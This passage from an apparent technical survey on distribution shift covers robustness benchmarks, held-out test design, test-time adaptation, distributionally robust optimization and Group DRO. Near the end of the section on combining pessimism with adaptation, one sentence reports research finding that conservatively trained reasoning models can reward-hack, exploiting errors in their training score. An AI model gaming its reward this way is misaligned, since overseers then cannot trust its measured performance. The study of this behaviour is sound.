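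Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main exception to the disappointing results, but it helped only a little. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the accuracy of a model trained with 300 million additional images dropped 7.5 points, where β predicted 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection had slightly negative effective robustness. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of the usual ImageNet training set. These models were less accurate but stayed on the curve. More data of the same kind therefore improved accuracy but not effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

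Training on artificially altered images can still help with some natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, combining two methods that alter training images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Extra training data gave up to 29.1. A technique can help a great deal with one natural shift and hardly at all with another, so developers have to test it on data close to the shift they expect.

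### Accuracy on the line

A curve like β is only informative if ordinary models lie close to it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that they often do. The researchers plotted ID accuracy against OOD accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from deep networks to older methods such as nearest neighbors and random forests, on axes that stretch the ends of the scale. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a later recreation of it, 1,060 models fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit). For satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

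Where such a line holds, the model with the best ID accuracy also has the best OOD accuracy. The line usually lies below the diagonal, so every model still loses accuracy, but the loss is predictable. Earlier theory did not imply this linear pattern. It bounded the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, which allowed any pattern within the bound.

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centers in a random direction. Then

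Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The random movement barely matters because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one a given classifier relies on. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 90% ID accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 97.7% falls to about 92%.

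The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the models and does not change the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The linear fit was weak when the noise was equally strong in all directions (R² of 0.44) and much stronger when the noise had the same correlations as the images (R² of 0.93).

Tumor detection did not follow the linear trend at all. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Heavily altering the training images narrowed this range but did not eliminate it. A developer who picked a model by its ID accuracy would have had little idea how accurate it would be at the new hospital.

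The correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can even be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had tied land use to geographic region and corrupted many of the labels. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for models that had not fitted all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early.

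Their explanation is that a model can memorize a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the task. Each such feature gets a small weight and causes little error on familiar data, but a shift that changes many of them together can cause a large error. In their simulations, adding data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorize. When labels are unreliable, a rising score on the usual test set can therefore be a sign that OOD accuracy is falling.

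A neat line on the plot can also be an artifact. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, predicted incomes in US census data after a language model had converted each person's record into a list of numbers. Many of the classifiers gave everyone the same answer. The accuracy of such a classifier is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so these classifiers all land on the same point of the plot, and this cluster can inflate the apparent correlation. Counting how often a model predicts each class is enough to catch the problem.

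### Pretrained models and the dispute over CLIP

Most current systems start from a model pretrained on broad data, which blurs the meaning of "out-of-distribution". Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained models on specific tasks, and accuracy generally improved on both test sets. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the two accuracies fell on the same line as for models trained from scratch, but on the wildlife photographs they fell on a different one. The researchers suspect that the variety of angles in ImageNet photographs helps with unfamiliar camera positions, and that it would help less with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

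The problem is most acute for CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from the web. CLIP can classify a photograph from written descriptions of the classes, without any training on the dataset in question, which is called zero-shot prediction. When such a model loses little accuracy on a shifted test set, it may have learned features from its varied training data that still work in new settings. Alternatively, its training data may already have included many images like those in the test, in which case the test is not out-of-distribution for this model. The theory of Miller and colleagues allows for the second explanation, because pretraining data can carry information about the direction of a shift and lift a model above the line.

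Their experiment on CIFAR-10, which tested ImageNet models without further training, suggests a third possibility. These models came closer to equal accuracy on the original and recreated test sets than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, presumably because they had no chance to learn the quirks of the original. Two CLIP models also lay slightly above the ordinary line, but below the ImageNet models. On this test, at least, CLIP's small advantage is hard to attribute to its captions or the scale of its data, because older models without either had a larger advantage. Two models on one simple dataset can't settle the general question, though. A better experiment would be to remove every training image that resembles the test set, retrain the model, and measure how much of the advantage remains.

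A model's scores on public benchmarks may reflect its familiarity with images from the web. If so, they won't carry over to a factory's own photographs, which have never been online. Private images are therefore a safer test when choosing a model. The test should use the final version of the model, because further training on a narrow task can change its robustness. Miller and colleagues mention parallel work in which models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during such training.

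### Recent tests of image and text classifiers

Newer benchmarks test models under conditions that vary by degree, rather than giving a single score. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench* by using an image generator to produce pictures of ImageNet objects under 14 changes of weather and style, each at five strengths. They tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded the strength at which each first failed on a picture. The ranking of the models depended on the type and strength of the change, so the best classifier in light snow may not be the best in heavy snow. Models that had learned from unlabeled images were more robust than models pretrained with labels on a larger dataset.

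Generated test images can have errors. Sometimes the generator adds so much snow that the object disappears and no classifier could identify it. Dünkel and colleagues' filter caught 88% of such images in a hand-labeled sample, so some remain. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the exact accuracy measured for any one model.

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much a text classifier's performance can be overstated when the test data come from the same collection as its training data. They trained detectors of machine-written text on one collection and tested them on others. Because false accusations can harm human writers, they measured the share of machine-written texts each detector caught while flagging no more than 1% of human ones. A detector trained on academic writing caught 92.4% on its own collection and 3.5%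 on a collection that covers ten kinds of text. One trained on the ten kinds caught 80.1% on its own collection and 3.8% on the academic one. Training on several collections helped, but performance on a collection left out of training stayed far below performance on those included.

The AUROC, a popular summary score, would have hidden some of these failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. In one test it was 0.920, yet the detector caught only 4.2% of machine-written texts when limited to flagging 1% of human texts. If 5% of human texts get higher scores than almost all machine-written ones, the AUROC can still be near 0.95. But to flag only 1% of human texts, the operator must set the threshold so high that almost no machine-written text exceeds it. When Shen and colleagues trained detectors on nine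 kinds of text and tested them on the tenth, the detectors made this kind of error, classifying many human texts as machine-written with near certainty. Developers should therefore measure a model at the threshold they will use.

### Language models and changing users

A chatbot has no fixed task, and its users decide what the inputs look like. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how changes in these inputs affect performance. It uses LENS, a testing framework built on a public collection of real prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers kept the English prompts and sorted them by date, by location and by type of user, based on how early someone had started and how many prompts they sent per day. This gave 192 settings, each with different prompts for training and testing,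 such as prompts from Tokyo for training and prompts from California for testing.

Researchers fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They compared each one with a model built from the same base model but trained on prompts of the kind used in the test. Both models answered 100 test prompts per setting, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged which answer was better.

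| Shift | Settings | Losses to the rival | Wins | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 64 | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| Other types of user | 56 | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Other locations | 72 | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are.

The average loss rate over the three kinds of shift is 73%. This rate measures how often a rival with matching training data gave the better answer, not how much better the answer was, so it does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. If the rival's answers were always slightly better, the loss rate would be 100%, even if every answer from both models was good enough for the user. The rate also depends on GPT-4o's preferences, which may differ from those of users.

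The three rows are not directly comparable either. In the tests over time, the rival trained on all prompts through the test month, so its data covered the same earlier months as the other model's. In the other two tests, the rivals' data came from a different group or place. This may partly explain why the loss rate over time is so much lower. The MAUVE scores don't explain the lower rate, since by that measure prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different months. Within the tests over time, Seegmiller and Preum found that both the shift and the loss rate tended to grow with the age of the training data.

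The study is most relevant to small, specialized models that a company fine-tunes on prompts from its own customers. The loss rates may not apply to the largest commercial models, which have far more parameters and were trained on a much wider range of prompts. These models are also harder to test from outside because their training data are not public, so a tester can't be sure that a prompt is new to the model. The best available substitute for prompts known to be new is material written after the training cutoff.

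Safety training raises the same question. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, mostly with examples of English conversation. The developer can hold out some languages and some types of task, such as operating other software, and measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests in them. The model might give few harmful answers in a held-out language only because it writes that language badly, so the test should also measure how well it handles harmless requests. For a cleaner estimate, the developer can train a second copy with the held-out languages included and compare the two on the same prompts, as in the mixed-to-test comparison.

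### Building a held-out test

A developer can build a useful test by asking how the people, places and times in deployment will differ from those in the data, and then splitting the data so that the training and test sets differ in the same ways.

A model that will be used on future data should be tested on the most recent data available. In the WILDS satellite dataset, images from 2013 to 2015, the years between the training and test periods, are used to choose settings. The time gap between training and test data should match the gap the model will face in use. If labels take six months to arrive and the model will run for a year before its next update, the test should cover data from six to eighteen months after the training data ends. Repeating the test with earlier cut-off dates shows whether performance declines steadily or drops because of one unusual year.

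If the model will move to new sites, every example from a test site has to stay out of training. A random split doesn't work because it puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Wildlife cameras, for example, take a burst of photographs each time an animal passes, and neighboring patches of a tissue slide share the same stain. One held-out site is not enough, because scores can differ widely between sites. On Camelyon17, the same ERM models scored 70.3% at the test hospital and 84.9% at another hospital that was also absent from training. Koh and colleagues had picked the test hospital because its images looked the most unusual, which suits a stress test but not an estimate of typical performance. With only a handful of sites, the developer can leave out each in turn, train on the rest, and report the whole range of results.

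Small groups need a larger share of the test set than they have of the population. With 50 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. This sampling error is a more serious problem when only the worst group's score is reported. If a model had a true accuracy of 80% on each of 16 groups, and the test had 50 examples from each, the lowest score would typically be around 70% by chance alone. With 1,000 examples per group, it would be about 78%. If a group has too few examples, a developer can collect more for the test or report the uncertainty alongside the score.

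Some losses in accuracy appear only when two changes coincide. In the satellite data, differences in accuracy between world regions showed up only when the test images also came from later years. Separate tests of new regions and later years would both have missed the problem. The final test should therefore include the combinations of changes that will occur in use.

It is also necessary to train the same model several times, because a single run could easily make a useless change look like an improvement. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs that differed only in their random seed.

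The developer also needs a separate set of shifted data for choosing between models and settings, because repeated use of the final test will tune the model to it. In WILDS, choosing on data from other new domains worked at least as well as choosing on ID data. Koh and colleagues note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier found the opposite on a different group of datasets. WILDS usually has many more domains, which may explain the difference. A developer with only two or three sites to spare may want to check whether the two methods pick the same model.

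The test cases used to forecast performance in use should be chosen without looking at any model's answers, rather than picked because the current model gets them wrong. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a ResNet-50 model misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Progress on a set like this looks much faster than progress on new photographs in general. Past failures are still worth keeping as a separate checklist.

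## Choosing between pessimism, adaptation and anticipation

When a held-out test shows an unacceptable drop in performance, the right response depends largely on what the developer knows about the shift before release and what information will arrive afterwards. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of driving in fog. An adaptive driver checks the visibility and adjusts the fog lights. A robust driver goes slowly however thick the fog is, which requires no measurements but wastes time when the fog is thin. Anticipation would mean reading the forecast before setting out.

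### What each strategy needs

Pessimism needs a believable set of possible distributions. Some common sets contain every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, or every distribution that concentrates on a fixed share of the training examples. Finn points out that a developer needs detailed knowledge during training, such as the domain of each example, to avoid the excessive caution of very broad sets. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) describes a compromise in which the developer states which mechanisms can change and how far, and argues that such sets are more realistic and lead to less conservative models. For the lung cancer tool described earlier, the set could let doctors' prescribing habits vary while the biology stays fixed.

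Adaptation needs data from the new domain in time to be useful, and those data must contain a signal that bears on the task. The signal is a particular problem for adaptation during use without labels, known as test-time adaptation. The algorithm can't minimize the real loss, so it minimizes a substitute, such as the uncertainty of the model's own predictions. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, study how long a model takes to recover after a shift. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of update steps grows in proportion to

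C / (B α² ε).

B is the number of inputs per step, ε is the excess loss the operator will tolerate, and α measures how well progress on the substitute translates into progress on the real task. Halving α quadruples the recovery time. C is 1 when the inputs are independent and larger when neighboring inputs are alike, as in video. With a C of 5, 100 inputs carry as much information as 20 independent ones. The substitute may also move the model in a partly wrong direction, which leaves an error that more time will not remove.

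Even a good signal may be too noisy to act on. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) analyzes a classifier for two equally common classes. Their inputs form bell curves centered at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's threshold is 0. A shift moves both curves by the same amount. The operator can keep the threshold or move it to the average of n new inputs. Moving it corrects the shift but adds sampling error, so it helps only if the shift is larger than about 2.24/√n, which is about 0.45 for 25 inputs and 0.22 for 100.

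The same change in the average input can also require opposite changes to the threshold. If the average rises from 0 to 1, both curves may have moved up by 1, and then the threshold should move up too. Or the curves may have stayed where they were while the positive class grew from 50% to 75% of cases. The best threshold is then below 0, so raising the threshold with the average makes the classifier worse. The full distribution of inputs can distinguish these two cases, but it can't reveal a concept shift like the one in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, where the same road-surface features indicate safe driving on a dry road and unsafe driving on a wet one.

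Anticipation needs a regular pattern of change and enough dated history to establish it. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, point out that without strong assumptions about how the data evolve, the future can be arbitrarily different from the past. Ten yearly datasets record only nine year-to-year changes, even if they contain millions of examples.

Modeling how data changes can greatly reduce error when the pattern is regular. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) includes a test on two crescents of points that rotate over time. With the small language model DistilBERT, a method that models the rotation had an error rate of 0.6%, compared with 12.7% for training on the latest period and 18.5% for ordinary training on all periods. Results on real data are more mixed, and none of the methods that Madaan and colleagues tested consistently beat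 the latest model.

### An example with squared loss

Suppose a model has to predict an outcome at a new site. The mean outcome is 0 at sites that supply 80% of the training data and 10 at sites that supply the other 20%. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the site's mean. This leaves out random variation around the mean, which would add an amount that no prediction can remove.

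If the model can't distinguish the sites, it has to make the same prediction everywhere. ERM predicts the average, 2. Its loss is 4 at the common sites and 64 at the rare ones, for an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16. The worst-case predictor predicts 5 and has a loss of 25 at both. This more than halves the loss at the rare sites but raises the average loss from 16 to 25.

Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how much the mix of sites could change. If a share s of deployment cases comes from sites with a mean of 10, the average loss of ERM is 4 + 60s. The worst-case predictor does better on average only when s exceeds 35%. A developer who is confident that s will not exceed 30% can protect against that smaller range by predicting 3. Compared with ERM, this raises the average loss from 16 to 17 if the mix stays the same, but lowers it from 22 to 21 if s reaches 30%.

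Now suppose that an adaptive model uses some unlabeled data from each site to identify which kind of site it is, and predicts 0 or 10 accordingly. It misidentifies either kind of site with probability q, and each mistake gives a loss of 100, so its expected loss is 100q. This is lower than the worst-case predictor's loss when q is below 0.25, and lower than ERM's average loss when q is below 0.16. A model that misidentifies 20% of sites is therefore a good choice for someone who must protect every kind of site, but not for someone who cares only about the average and expects the mix of sites to stay the same.

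Whether anticipation helps depends on how likely a trend is to continue. Suppose the mean at one site rises by 1 each period, from 0 to 9 over ten periods, and the next value is 10 with probability p and 8 otherwise. Keeping the latest value means predicting 9, which gives a squared loss of 1 either way. Extrapolating means predicting 10, which gives a loss of 0 if the rise continues and 4 if it reverses, or 4(1 − p) on average. Extrapolation is better only if p exceeds 0.75.

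The threshold depends on the alternative to a continued rise. If the mean would otherwise stay at 9, extrapolation is better whenever p exceeds 0.5. The length of the history also matters. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another rise after k rises in a row as (k + 1)/(k + 2), assuming that every step has the same unknown chance of being a rise. Two rises give 0.75, which only equals the earlier threshold, and nine give 0.91. The rule doesn't account for a new policy or a new competitor that ends the trend.

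Most of the benefit in this example comes from using recent data. A model that predicts the average of the whole history, 4.5, has a loss of 30.25 if the next value is 10. Predicting the latest value instead reduces the loss to 1, so extrapolation can reduce it by at most 1 more.

### Does pessimism assume the least?

Finn's ordering, in which pessimism makes the fewest assumptions and anticipation the most, holds for broad uncertainty sets. In the example, the prediction of 5 depends only on the two possible means, so a developer can calculate it without knowing how common each kind of site is, how to tell the kinds apart, or where a trend is heading.

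Narrower sets require more knowledge. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group in the training data, needs group labels, as Finn acknowledges. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that several later methods train without these labels but still use them in the validation data, which is used to choose between models and settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods after selecting the final version of each by its worst-group accuracy, which also requires group labels.

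Group labels are not always essential. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method, POTER, that weights training examples with the help of a small reference set. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background of a photograph is a misleading clue to the kind of bird, about 60 reference examples were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 89.8%, though these examples had group labels. The researchers report that POTER can also do well without group labels if the validation data represent the test distribution. But a developer with such data already knows a good deal about the shift and has much of what adaptation would need.

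In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments using only past records. The first succeeded in 700 of 1,000 cases and the second in both of its two cases. The second has the higher success rate, but a pessimistic agent compares the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals, which are about 67% and 34%, and chooses the first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the principle with a similar choice between options that have unequal amounts of data.

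For a robot or another system that acts in many steps, calculating such intervals is much harder. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, of whom Finn is one, train a model of the environment on the records and let the agent practice in it with a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

In this formula, r is the estimated reward for taking action a in situation s, u estimates the error in the model's forecast of what happens next, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the actual error, an agent's true return is at least as high as its return in the penalized model. In practice, they use a heuristic for u, the variance that the learned models predict, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

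*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that penalties of this kind are good at detecting errors in the model but less accurate at detecting data unlike the records. This weakness is less serious than it may seem, because Yu and colleagues' guarantee concerns error rather than distance from the data, and a model can be accurate some distance from its data. Scale is a bigger practical problem. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the typical size of the disagreement between trained models, another common measure of uncertainty, depends on the task. A penalty that makes an agent sensibly careful in one task could therefore be negligible in another.

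Anticipation doesn't always make all of adaptation's assumptions, although the ordering also implies that it does. A hospital can prepare a pneumonia model for winter in October, before it has any data from that winter, if it has records of past winters and reason to think the next will be similar. Adaptation would have to wait for that winter's patients. A developer therefore learns more by listing the available information than by asking which strategy assumes least in general.

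### Known size or known direction

A developer who chooses pessimism still has to decide how large a shift to prepare for. DRO often takes this as a radius r and protects against every distribution within that distance of the training data. Robust satisficing starts instead from a tolerable loss τ. It looks for the decision with the smallest number k for which

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k · d(Q, P̂)

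holds for every distribution Q, where d(Q, P̂) is the distance between Q and the training data P̂. The loss may exceed τ after a shift, but a small k ensures that it does so slowly. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, developed an algorithm of this type, with one performance guarantee that doesn't depend on the amount of shift.

In August 2026, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived upper limits on the loss of each method beyond the best achievable loss after the shift. Apart from similar terms that all three methods share, the limits are:

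- for ERM, L times the size of the shift, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can grow with distance;
- for DRO, L times the part of the shift that lies beyond the radius, plus a penalty that grows with r;
- for satisficing, k times the size of the shift, plus the extra training loss that the developer has agreed to tolerate.

Satisficing makes the loss grow more slowly with the shift, since k is never larger than L. DRO instead removes the part of the shift that its radius covers.

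If the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the comparison favors DRO. Setting r to that size puts the true distribution inside the set, so the shift term disappears, while the two methods' penalties are nearly equal in large samples. If the developer knows the direction but underestimates the size, satisficing can have the lower limit. This is guaranteed when the assumed size is at most (1 − k/L) times the true size. If k is 40% of L, for example, an assumed shift of at most 60% of the real one is enough. If the assumed size is correct or too large, the theory doesn't show which method is better.

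These results compare upper limits on the losses, and the actual losses could rank differently. Li and colleagues therefore simulated a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. Each unsold item costs 1, and each missing item costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. When the size of the shift was known and 500 directions were drawn at random, DRO generally had a lower loss than satisficing, which did worse overall than ERM. When the direction was known but the size was greatly underestimated, satisficing could beat DRO if demand rose mainly for product 2. If demand rose mainly for product 1, both methods tended to protect the wrong product, and satisficing quickly got worse as the assumed size increased.

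A developer who has measured past differences between sites or years can use them to set the radius r for DRO. Satisficing is worth testing when the direction of the shift is clear, as with growing demand, but past forecasts have underestimated its size. Without either kind of information, a developer has no principled way to set r or τ from the training data.

### A decision procedure

1. Try the simple baselines first. One is to train on more varied data, which was the main way to gain effective robustness in the tests by Taori and colleagues. If some groups are rare, balancing them in the training set is also a strong baseline, according to *Peel, Don't Whack*. The other is to retrain on recent data. Madaan and colleagues compared a model of news text from January 2012 with one that they updated every month. The older model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was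 30% higher on later months. If a baseline meets the requirement on the held-out test, there is no need for anything more complicated.

2. Decide whether the average loss or the loss at the worst site matters more. An online shop may accept poor recommendations for a few customers in exchange for better ones overall. A hospital group may not accept a diagnostic tool that fails at one of its hospitals.

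3. Find out whether adaptation would work. Give the model as many unlabeled inputs from a held-out domain as it would have in use, in a realistic order, and compare it with the unchanged model. The order can be decisive. When Jhawar and Wang rearranged the same images in 36 tests with natural domain shifts, the best of five options, one of which was not to adapt, changed in 33 of them.

4. If the data have dates, test anticipation at several past cutoffs. At each one, forecast the next period from earlier data only, and compare the result with a model retrained on the latest period. The forecast should win at most cutoffs, and its worst failure should be tolerable.

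5. If neither adaptation nor anticipation passes, use past differences between domains to build an uncertainty set, and train for the worst case within it. Measure how much average performance this costs.

6. If no set is believable, restrict the model to familiar cases and send the rest to people.

The site example shows what can happen when a choice rests on a false assumption.

| Response | Loss if the assumption holds | Loss if it fails |
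|---|---|---|
| Predict 2 (ERM) | 16 on average, with the old mix of sites | 64, if every new site has a mean of 10 |
| Predict 5 (pessimism) | 25 at every site | 225, at a new kind of site with a mean of 20 |
| Identify the site, then predict 0 or 10 (adaptation) | 0, if every identification is right | 50, if half of them are wrong |
| Extrapolate the rising mean (anticipation) | 0, if the rise continues | 4, if it reverses |

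Pessimism lowers average performance on ordinary test data, and a developer can measure that loss before release. Bad adaptation happens during use and can go unnoticed for a long time if no labels arrive. If errors are hard to detect or reverse, pessimism may be the better choice even when its loss is somewhat higher, because that loss is predictable.

### Combining pessimism with adaptation

A developer can also make a model adapt further when the evidence is stronger. In the site example, the adaptive model could predict 10q when the data suggest a mean of 0, and 10(1 − q) when they suggest a mean of 10. If it misidentifies 20% of sites, it predicts 2 or 8. At either kind of site, the loss is 4 with probability 0.8 and 64 with probability 0.2, which averages 16. Switching fully between 0 and 10 would give an average loss of 20, and always predicting 5 would give 25.

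The expected loss of this compromise is 100q(1 − q), whatever the mix of sites. The model adapts fully if the identifications are perfect, and predicts 5, like the worst-case predictor, if they are no better than a coin toss. Its expected loss never exceeds 25 as long as the developer has the right value of q.

Underestimating q removes this protection. If the developer assumes 0.1 but the true value is 0.4, the model predicts 1 or 9 and has an expected loss of 33. If the developer had assumed 0.3, the expected loss would have been 25. A value near the upper end of the error rates on held-out sites is therefore safer.

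*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to agents that learn new tasks. The researchers train several policies, each for a wider range of tasks than the last, and use experience in the new setting to choose among them. Training for a wider range helps a policy cope with unusual tasks but makes it slower to adapt to familiar ones.

Pessimistic training doesn't always make later adaptation safer. A common way to train a language model conservatively is to keep it close to its original behavior while it learns from fixed data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, such training can increase reward hacking when learning continues online, meaning that the model exploits errors in the score it is trained on instead of doing the task better. A developer who combines the two stages should also test the model after the online stage,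 on a measure that the training score doesn't influence.

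## Pessimism in training: preparing for the worst distribution

A developer who chooses pessimism can restrict what the model does after deployment or change its training objective. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) changes the objective from the average loss to the worst expected loss over an uncertainty set of distributions. The developer has to choose this set before training, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

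### Three uncertainty sets

Finn lists three common choices for the set of distributions to prepare for. One is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a distance ε of the training data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the examples would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If 10% of the people in a set of records earned $5,000 more and nothing else changed, the distance would be $500.

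Adversarial training is a special case. Its usual version lets every example move, but none by more than ε:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

Here δᵢ is the change to input i, and θ and ℓ are again the model's parameters and the loss. For photographs, ε might be 3% of the brightness range for each pixel, so a person can barely see the change. Finn remarks that training against such changes does not prepare a model for natural shifts. Replacing the forest behind a bird with a lake changes most pixels by far more than 3%. Raising ε doesn't solve the problem, because a change large enough to replace the background is also large enough to replace the bird, which would make the label wrong. In the image tests by Taori and colleagues, robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with robustness on new photographs, which fits this explanation.

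The second set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the training data. The worst-case loss is then the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose seven of ten training examples have a loss of 0.1 and the other three have losses of 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0.

| α | Examples that count | CVaR |
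|---|---|---|
| 100% | All ten | 0.44 |
| 50% | The worst five | 0.78 |
| 20% | The worst two | 1.60 |
| 10% | The worst one | 2.00 |

At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary training loss. Smaller percentages are attractive because the developer doesn't need to know which groups exist. Any group that makes up at least 20% of these examples has an average loss of at most 1.60.

The third set contains all mixtures of groups that the developer names in advance. An average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them, so the worst mixture always consists of a single group. The objective becomes

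minimize max over groups g of the average loss in group g.

In Group DRO, a group with 1% of the training data may make up all of the deployment data, so the set of possible distributions includes very large shifts. But the distribution within each group must stay the same, which excludes most of the implausible distributions in the other two sets.

### Why a large set makes a model too cautious

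In a group of inputs that look alike, 90% might have label A and 10% label B, perhaps because of recording errors. A model trained with ERM and the usual logarithmic loss would then give A a probability of 90%. With CVaR at α = 50%, the worst case can double the share of B to 20%, so the best prediction for A is 80%. At α = 20%, the worst case can multiply the share of B by five, so the best prediction for A is 50%, even though A is right nine times out of ten.

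A second problem is that the examples with the highest loss may not come from the group that needs help. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Just Train Twice* using Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land and water. Waterbirds on land are the hardest group for an ERM model and make up about 1% of the training images. During CVaR training, their share of the highest-loss examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%, and at some points the objective gave extra weight to as few as 20% of that group's images.

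CVaR training brought small gains in three of four tests. On Waterbirds, for example, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 75.9%. The gain was larger on CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 47.2% to 64.4%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%.

### The Group DRO algorithm

Computing the loss of every group before every update would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a weight for each group and adjust it during training:

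1. Give each of the m groups a weight of 1/m.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples and compute the loss for each group in it.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model's parameters as usual, but scale each example's contribution by the weight of its group.
6. Return to step 2.

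Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 1. Step 3 gives 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 ≈ 1.36. Dividing by their sum, 1.97, gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, the next round would give 0.17 and 0.83. Normally the second group's loss falls as its examples gain influence, and the weights stop moving when the losses are equal.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Updating the group weights gradually avoids this problem and adds less than 5% to the training time. The model needs group labels only during training.

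If the loss is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, some set of weights fixed at the start leads to the same model as Group DRO. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the DRO solution. Even where good weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

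The algorithm updates the model's parameters with plain gradient steps, but most current training uses adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which choose a separate step size for each parameter. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) combine group weights with Adam in an optimizer called ALSO. They prove that it converges for non-convex losses and report that it outperforms both ordinary training and earlier DRO methods. ALSO also penalizes weights that move far from their starting values, with a strength λ. For two groups of equal size with constant losses of 0.2 and 1.0, Group DRO would eventually put all the weight on the second group. With ALSO's penalty at λ = 1, the best weights are 0.31 and 0.69.

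### Why Group DRO needs regularization

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. On CelebA, where the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 images, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

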